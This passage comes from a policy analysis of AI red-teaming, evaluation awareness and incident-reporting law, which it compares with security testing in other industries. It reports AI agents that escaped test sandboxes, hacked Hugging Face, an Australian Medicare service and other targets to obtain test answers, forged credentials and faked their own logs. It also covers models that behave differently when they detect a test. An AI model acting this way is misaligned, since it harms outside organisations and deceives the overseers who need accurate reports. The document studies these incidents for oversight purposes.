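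The speed of AI progress is easier to measure than the capability of a particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore good evidence that officials will have to update their tests often, but weaker evidence that any one model is below a legal threshold.

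### Whether they tried the right things

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote the best-known criticism of AI red-teaming, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They asked whether the practice was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning something that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, along with 104 research papers.

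The results depended heavily on who did the testing. Crowdworkers and visitors to public events had limited time, typically 30 to 50 minutes per task in the crowdsourced exercises. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that took longer to trigger could go untested, and readers could not tell this from a report that only listed the findings.

The research papers had a similar bias. Of the 104, 69 covered only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 covered only harms that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information.

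All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to cancel a release. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the developers had properly fixed what the testers found. They also noted that a company's own red team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release. Outside testers may recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

But in every case, red-teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. People who quote the "security theater" line tend to leave this out. Feffer and colleagues objected to using red-teaming as an answer to every worry about safety, and wanted companies to do it alongside other evaluations. They also asked companies to list the major risks their testers had knowingly left out, which would make a clean result much easier to interpret.

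Some of this has improved since 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team attacks whole products instead of models alone. AISI has retested some safeguards after the developer strengthened them, and developers have published accounts of specific fixes. Feffer and colleagues had little comparable evidence to examine in 2024.

Other complaints still hold. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Testers also have to guess what might go wrong before they can test for it. AISI, for example, built its test for attacks on outside software only after its accident in July.

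### Whether the model behaved normally

A model might be able to detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. This matters because the model may then behave differently than it would outside the test.

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use, using 746 transcripts drawn from both. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best. Companies have since released stronger models, which are probably at least as good at recognizing tests.

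These scores don't show that models think about testing when nobody asks, or that they act on it, and the evidence on that is patchier. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures may understate how often the model noticed, since it could recognize a test without mentioning it.

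A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort results in either direction. The model might behave well because it detects that it is being watched, or badly because it treats the test as a simulation with no real consequences.

Nayan and colleagues tested whether context changes models' behaviour. On average, their models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better during tests. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, but most of the 140 comparisons showed no significant effect. The models were also much smaller than frontier ones. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every score.

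Some researchers try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that this is an unreliable target, because a model can frame its situation as a test in several ways that lead to different behaviour. Reducing awareness overall might not reduce the kind that makes test results most misleading.

It may also be getting harder to notice when a model changes its behaviour depending on who it thinks is asking. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that frontier models tended to give more cautious answers to people they took to be AI lab employees. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, and that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models' reasoning no longer does.

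Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right. Testers can't get realistic samples until people have started using the model, and the model can more easily recognise tests run before then.

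### Whether people use the system that testers examined

Suppose a red team clears an AI model called Halyard in May. In June its developer lets it send email, and in July a hospital trains its own version on patient letters. The May report may still be accurate about the version the team tested, but nobody is using that version anymore.

Customising a model can undo its safeguards. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's refusals and recover its harmful abilities. Even training on harmless examples can weaken the refusals, so someone could do it by accident. This affects models that anyone can download and commercial models whose owners let customers retrain them.

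New connections can also introduce flaws. CSET points out that testing a language model alone won't reveal flaws that arise when an app built on it exchanges data with other services, such as a search engine or a weather service. It describes a red-teaming result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

Tests before public release also don't cover what the company does with the model in the meantime, so a clean report on the day of release can't protect anyone from what happened inside the company during the previous three months. AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's summary of METR's November study of the company. If so, in-house models are already doing important work before outsiders finish assessing them.

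Assessments of in-house use can also arrive late. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, which is only slightly longer than that delay.

### What a clean result is still worth

Red-teaming is still useful because it is much better at showing that a flaw exists than at showing that none does. If a tester gets Halyard to leak a user's files, it no longer matters whether the team had enough time or picked the right threats, because the developer can confirm the flaw by repeating the attack. The developer should still check whether the version on sale has the same flaw, but that is easier than determining whether any flaws remain.

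A fictional example shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose there is a 40% chance before the test that Halyard has a particular serious flaw. If the flaw exists, the testers have some chance of detecting it. If it doesn't, they have a 2% chance of reporting it by mistake.

| Chance of detecting the flaw if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean test | Chance that it exists after a finding |
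|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 77% |
| 50% | 25% | 94% |
| 90% | 6% | 97% |

When a flaw has a 40% chance of existing, a report of it from even a very weak team nearly doubles that chance, but a clean result from the same team lowers it only to 38%. A clean result from a team that would catch the flaw 90% of the time is strong evidence that the flaw is absent. To interpret a clean result, officials mostly need to know the team's detection rate, which testers rarely measure.

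A team's record helps show how much it proves when the team finds nothing. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has attacked, so if it ever failed with the usual time and access, that would be much stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from a team with no record. AISI would still have to rule out a problem with the test.

Better elicitation raises the detection rate, and so does repeated testing. If a second team also had a 50% chance of finding Halyard's flaw and worked independently, two clean results would lower the chance that the flaw exists to about 15%. If the second team used the same attacks as the first, its clean result would add very little. Hiring people with different skills, or giving them a different kind of access, would be more useful.

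Monitoring after release helps catch rare flaws that testers are unlikely to find in advance. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 300 conversations would miss it 99.7% of the time, but a million real conversations would contain about ten examples. CSET suggests releasing a model to a small group of users first, which would expose fewer people while the developer looks for such flaws.

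Monitoring can't help with copies that people run on their own computers, and it catches a flaw only after it has affected somebody. The ten examples would also be in the developer's logs, so a government would hear about them only if the developer noticed them and passed them on.

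## Regular information-sharing: the duties and the record

Whether a developer must tell a government about something alarming in its logs depends on where it operates and what went wrong. American companies promised in 2023 to share such information. A federal duty to share it followed in early 2024 and lasted about a year. The duties now in force come from American states and the EU. Their first serious test was a series of breaches in the summer of 2026.

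### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. One commitment was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous or emergent capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards. It didn't specify how often the companies would share this information, in what form or with which government office.

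Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

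Four of the 30 questions were about information-sharing, including one on whether the company shared information with government. The method suits that question badly, because a company that briefed officials every week but published nothing would score zero on it, while one that announced a single briefing might get the point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that some may lack the authority to reveal what they have told a government. Their study is good evidence that the public couldn't check this promise, but it can't show what officials received.

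The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership probably raised their scores directly, since another question was whether a company had a forum for sharing information.

The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did for each one. They also want companies to make clear what they changed because of the commitments.

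### A federal duty that lasted a year

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and what their red teams had found. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence.

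The duty took effect about three months later. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) noted that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two developers could therefore have sent in results that officials could not compare. The order also covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few models had used that much computing by the end of 2024, so some companies may have had little to report.

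In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

No public record shows which companies reported, what their red-team results were, or whether officials acted on them. The order is evidence that a government can create a reporting duty within months, but not that the reports improved safety.

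### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm:

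- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

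Every three months, large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of frontier models (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing. This is the only part of SB 53 that routinely gives the state information about in-house models, and what officials get depends on what the company decided to assess.

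The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and no developer may punish a protected employee for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who maintained Halyard's servers would be among the first to notice if the model left its test environment, but she might not be protected if she reported it.

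### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two.

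The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories specific deadlines, which start when a company learns that its model was involved. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each new model and, for their most capable models, must update that report at least every six months.

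| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | In force since January 2026 |
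| RAISE Act, incidents | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code, incidents | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Applies to signatories |
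| EU Code, model reports | Release of a covered model | By release, with limited delays allowed; then at least every six months for the most capable | Applies to signatories |

Suppose Halyard broke into a hospital during a test and copied patient records, but nobody was hurt. California and New York would require a report only if Halyard had also deceived its developer and the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The EU Code would require a first report of a serious breach of this kind within five days. If a patient died as a result, the deadline would be 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and ten days under the Code.

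### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had done something similar to a real company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal server. On 26 May an agent got onto the internet without permission. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its tests of the models' hacking ability.

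Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. The main intrusion began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it also told law enforcement. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

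Law enforcement therefore heard about the attack from the victim before the developer knew its models were responsible. It's less clear when OpenAI told the government. The National (2026) could not establish on 23 July whether anyone had notified the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no date.

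OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the models often assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's account doesn't mention telling any government.

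On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A week later, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described attacks that outside researchers had found and OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites.

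*OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says four of these attempts took place between 25 May and 21 June, while agents were doing ordinary data-gathering. One succeeded on 18 June, when an agent got into an Australian service that holds Medicare statistics. It reached some non-public files, but officials have found no evidence that it reached patient records. Australia criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to tell it about the breach.

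On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. In another disclosure, it said its models had interacted unexpectedly with several American government sites, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites two people briefed on the matter who said the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. Four more incidents followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months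 later.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When government or victims learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents get onto the internet | From 26 May | One team in late May | Not public | August |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare statistics service | 18 June | Not public | About three months later | September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–12 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
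| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic notified victims on 27 July | 30 July |

### What the dates show about deadlines

Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. Even if SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied to these breaches, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic until 8 August to report its three breaches. Both companies had told the public by then, so the deadline would not have made either company disclose sooner. A 72-hour deadline would have required Anthropic to report a few days earlier.

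The longest known delay, at least 12 weeks between Anthropic's first incident and its discovery, came before the reporting deadline would have started. Even a one-hour deadline would not help if nobody at the company was looking for incidents. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have caught the early activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running those monitors on the tests involved. A duty to monitor in-house models, or to review past test runs regularly, would probably have helped more than a shorter deadline.

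Australia's case may be different. If OpenAI knew in July or August what its agent had done there, a deadline could have saved weeks, but nobody has published the date it found out.

The summer also produced the best evidence that information-sharing works. Anthropic says it began its review because OpenAI had published an account of its own, and it found its three incidents within two days. The affected organisations could then start repairing systems they hadn't known were compromised. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's disclosure made a difference. No law required that disclosure, though, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with a state agency, Anthropic might never have heard of it.

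### Whether any law required a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that none of the summer breaches triggered the law.

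Arnold and Llerena show why it is hard to tell whether the law covers the incident. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category, which has three parts, could apply. The models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may have used every available method without trying to hide anything. The law's exception for evaluations does not clearly excuse the incident either, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation therefore goes further than the law's text.

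The third part, which requires the incident to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. An AI that can break into a company unprompted is more worrying than one that can't, but almost any improvement in capability raises the risk somewhat. Arnold and Llerena think it is far from clear that the attack met all three parts.

OpenAI later published details that bear on the first part, including that some of its agents had forged credentials. Mission Local also reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found agents faking parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than anything known in July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote. A company with 15 days to decide whether to report might not have discovered the faking in time.

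Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. The bill had a broader category for models that act without a user's request, and gave developers 72 hours to report. But it also required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same objection.

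The EU Code seems to fit better because it lists cyberattacks. If it applied to this attack, OpenAI's five days to report it would have ended on 25 July. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack existed only inside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the Code might still cover the attack. OpenAI's posts about the attack don't mention a report to the AI Office. The Commission could not yet fine anyone when the attack happened.

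Governments eventually acted without a mandatory report. On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finalised its voluntary hacking tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and later subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company on 16 November. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its products (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

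### SB 53's first year

The public doesn't yet know how many incident reports California has received. Cal OES must publish an annual summary, without company names, starting in 2027. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Outsiders have had more success checking the documents that companies must publish. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model that reached the "high" cybersecurity risk level without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this (Fortune, 2026). In September the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).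 Neither allegation proves a violation, but the group could make them only because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them. It couldn't have checked a confidential report in the same way.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's review of SB 53, defends the law's basic design. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that lawmakers need to write better rules. It relies on companies to manage risks and disclose how they do it, and on government bodies to verify what the companies say.

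Carnegie's review calls California's SB 53 a critical first step. That seems fair for the published frameworks but premature for incident reports, since the most important incident of the year fell outside the law. The review concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate companies' claims. It discloses that some of its contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

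California may soon tighten the rules, though the changes are still proposals. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout development and let the state order an emergency shutdown.

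### Definitions that require the answer first

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the state laws is that a company must understand an incident before it knows whether to report it. Officials want reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but under the current definition, the law requires a report only after someone has established both.

Under one proposal, the duty to report would depend on how much the government could learn from an event. A company would report anything unexpected that revealed advanced hacking or biological capabilities, or a failure of the company's security, whether or not it caused harm. A regulator could adjust the list of reportable events as some kinds of incident became familiar. The duty would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack.

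Officials might receive too many reports. Anthropic's three incidents came from six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, which is manageable. But Mission Local reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found the unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack, so a badly written rule might produce hundreds of reports about one event. The rule would need to define connected actions as a single incident, and minor cases could go into a quarterly summary.

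Writing a detailed report also takes time that engineers may need to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest companies could send a simple notice first and a full account later. The EU Code already works roughly this way. Follow-up reports would have been useful in OpenAI's case, because its first account was incomplete. In a 28 July update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. Two months later, it had notified more than 100 organisations of agent activity.

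### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that reports an incident invites an investigation, bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, while one that stays silent may avoid all of these. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Companies may draw the same lesson from California's lawsuit, whatever its merits.

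A hypothetical example shows why small penalties do little to encourage reporting. Suppose Halyard's developer expects to lose $20 million in business if it reports an incident, and sees a 10% chance of being found out if it doesn't. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine for not reporting is only $100,000. The penalty would have to reach $200 million before the fine alone made reporting worthwhile. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be that large for a company with about $6.7 billion in annual revenue. Many developers will report anyway for reasons other than the fine, since they also care about their reputations and may want to obey the law.

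Governments could instead make reporting less risky for companies. They could promise not to use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, as aviation authorities do in some cases for pilots who report mistakes. Prosecutors could still use facts they found elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies that look hard for problems aren't worse off for finding them.

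With legal protection, a company could report its negligence early and then claim immunity. A reasonable compromise would protect prompt and complete reports, but not deliberate wrongdoing or incidents the company had hidden. It should still let victims sue for the damage. None of this has been tried long enough with frontier AI to show how many more incidents companies would report.

Employees can also reveal incidents that a company hides or fails to recognise. One OpenAI team saw warning signs about seven weeks before OpenAI understood them. Better internal reporting might have been enough, since there's no evidence that anyone tried to silence the team. If managers did ignore a warning, though, SB 53 would protect the employee who raised it only if assessing or managing these risks was part of their job. Extending the protection to every employee and contractor would add little burden.

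A regular reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company must summarise "any assessment" of risk, it can shorten the summary by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess risks from internal use, but it lets them choose the method.

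### Keeping secrets and still being useful

Companies worry that reports will expose trade secrets or help attackers copy an incident. SB 53 addresses this by exempting incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law, according to bill text published by Sidley. Cal OES's annual report must also leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

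This level of secrecy makes sense for a working attack, but it prevents the kind of benefit that OpenAI's public disclosure produced in July. Removing names may not protect the companies either, because there are so few frontier developers that journalists could often guess which one had the incident. It would be better to keep technical details confidential but quickly warn other developers and possible victims. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to do this where appropriate.

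The content of the reports may matter more than who reads them. SB 53 requires little beyond the date of an incident, why it qualifies and a short description. OpenAI voluntarily published a timeline, its explanation of the causes and what it had changed, but this still left gaps. METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour for OpenAI, but agreed not to investigate whether the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded. California had to use its investigative powers to ask about security, because neither the reports required by SB 53 nor the outside report would have covered it.

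### When the agency can't use what it gets

Cal OES has plenty of experience with emergencies but little with AI training runs. An official who receives a two-paragraph summary of Halyard's in-house risks would need to know which follow-up questions to ask. Carnegie's review says the choices that will shape the law for years include how to sort incident information. The office is starting to hire people who could do this work, including one of the review's writers.

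Even a capable state agency might lack the authority or the secret intelligence to act. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government will usually take the lead on national security, but that some state laws, particularly Illinois's, restrict how agencies can share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. If Halyard's developer warned Illinois that its new model could hack power grids, the federal officials best placed to judge the warning might never see it.

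SB 53 tries to reduce duplication by letting Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that a developer could then meet California's reporting requirement by following the federal rules. Cal OES currently has no general federal duty to report frontier AI incidents that it could accept, because the one in Executive Order 14110 no longer applies and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary.

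Arnold and Llerena also propose sharing selected reports with allies. The EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities in countries that have suitable confidentiality agreements with them. Such an agreement might have helped Australia last summer, but only if OpenAI had first told someone what its agent had done.

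## What testing and reporting have achieved in other industries

Governments have not required AI red-teaming or incident reports for long enough to show whether either reduces harm. Nuclear plants, airports, banks and airlines have had similar regimes for much longer. Their records leave little doubt that mock attacks find faults, but evidence that anyone is safer as a result is much harder to find. None of these regimes has been tested with a randomised experiment like the one researchers ran with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

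### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages a mock assault on every commercial nuclear plant every three years. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how inspectors walk around the site, study where the guards stand and rehearse attacks on a mock-up of the plant. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they then plan an assault on the plant's weak points. During the assault, the attackers try to reach safety equipment and pretend to destroy enough of it that the loss would damage the reactor core. The plant's normal guards keep protecting it while a second team of guards fights the mock attackers.

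Inspectors take the attackers' strength from the NRC's "design-basis threat", which describes the equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat. This gives the test a fairly clear pass mark, but a plant that passes every time could still fall to a larger force.

In the 1990s, an earlier version of these exercises exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC made the design-basis threat more demanding, and in 2005 Congress required an exercise at each plant at least every three years. Failures are now rare, with no more than two ineffective exercises a year since 2018. In 2025, the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, a failure rate of 6%.

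Some of that improvement is probably real, since the mock attackers became stronger over the same period. But the scoring also changed, and from 2004 the attackers came from a security company that guarded nearly half of the country's plants. The NRC has rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of "very low" significance. That rating is surprising for a failed defence, but the details are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is fair.

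None of this shows that the exercises have prevented an attack. No saboteur has ever caused a release of radiation at an American nuclear plant, even when the mock attackers were doing well in the exercises.

The number of faults found can fall partly because inspectors check less, as happened in the NRC's other security inspections. Inspectors reported 64 findings in 2025, 48% fewer than the year before. They carried out 162 inspections, down from 180, and from June they had instructions to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant was performing badly. The NRC attributes the drop in findings partly to the change in how it inspects. An AI testing body that reported fewer jailbreaks would likewise need to report how thoroughly it had searched for them.

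The nuclear plant test may soon become less independent. The NRC plans to stop running the exercises after 2028 and instead observe a single one that each plant's operator conducts. Operators know their plants' weaknesses well, so their exercises could be good, but they would also have a reason to avoid testing the attack most likely to embarrass them.

The design-basis threat could transfer to AI quite well. Officials could specify, for example, that Halyard's safeguards must hold against a biology graduate with $10,000, 100 hours and every jailbreak published online. Two teams could still disagree about whether that attacker was realistic, but they would be running the same test. AISI's figures for how long safeguards take to break would also be easier to use if officials had decided beforehand how many hours they must hold.

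### Undercover tests at airports

The *security force* page of POWER, an energy trade magazine, reports one failure in 23 nuclear exercises in 2014 and contrasts it with the far worse results of airport screeners. The comparison is a little unfair because nuclear guards in an exercise know that an attack is coming, while the investigators who test airport screeners pose as ordinary passengers.

In June 2015 ABC News revealed that investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. TSA then retrained its screeners and cut back a program that had sent passengers without background checks through faster, lighter screening.

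Two years later, ABC News reported from an unnamed source that the failure rate in a new round was about 80%. The 70 tests in 2015 imply a failure rate between about 88% and 99%, so a fall to 80% would be a real improvement if the two rounds were equally difficult. The government classified the detailed results, so nobody outside it can check.

Even if the improvement was real, four out of five mock weapons still got through after a public scandal, a change of leadership and a national retraining programme. Finding the fault was evidently easier than fixing it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, came to a similar conclusion about TSA's own undercover tests. TSA had set up a formal process in 2015 to deal with system-wide weaknesses, but by September 2018 it had not formally resolved any of the nine that its testers had submitted.

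We can infer even less about harm from these tests. Nobody blew up an American airliner in the years when screeners were missing 95% of the mock weapons. Would-be bombers are rare, intelligence agencies catch some of them, and others may stay away because they don't know how poor the screening is. The failure rate is therefore a bad measure of the danger to passengers, even though it is a good measure of the checkpoint. The same caution applies to AISI's finding that it can eventually break every safeguard it attacks.

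AI overseers could copy the practice of testing without warning. Model developers normally know when government testers are at work. An undercover test through an ordinary paid account would show whether the company notices a determined attacker and how long it takes to respond. The testers would need some legal protection, and a senior person at the company would need to be able to stop the test if something went wrong.

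### Hacking banks with permission

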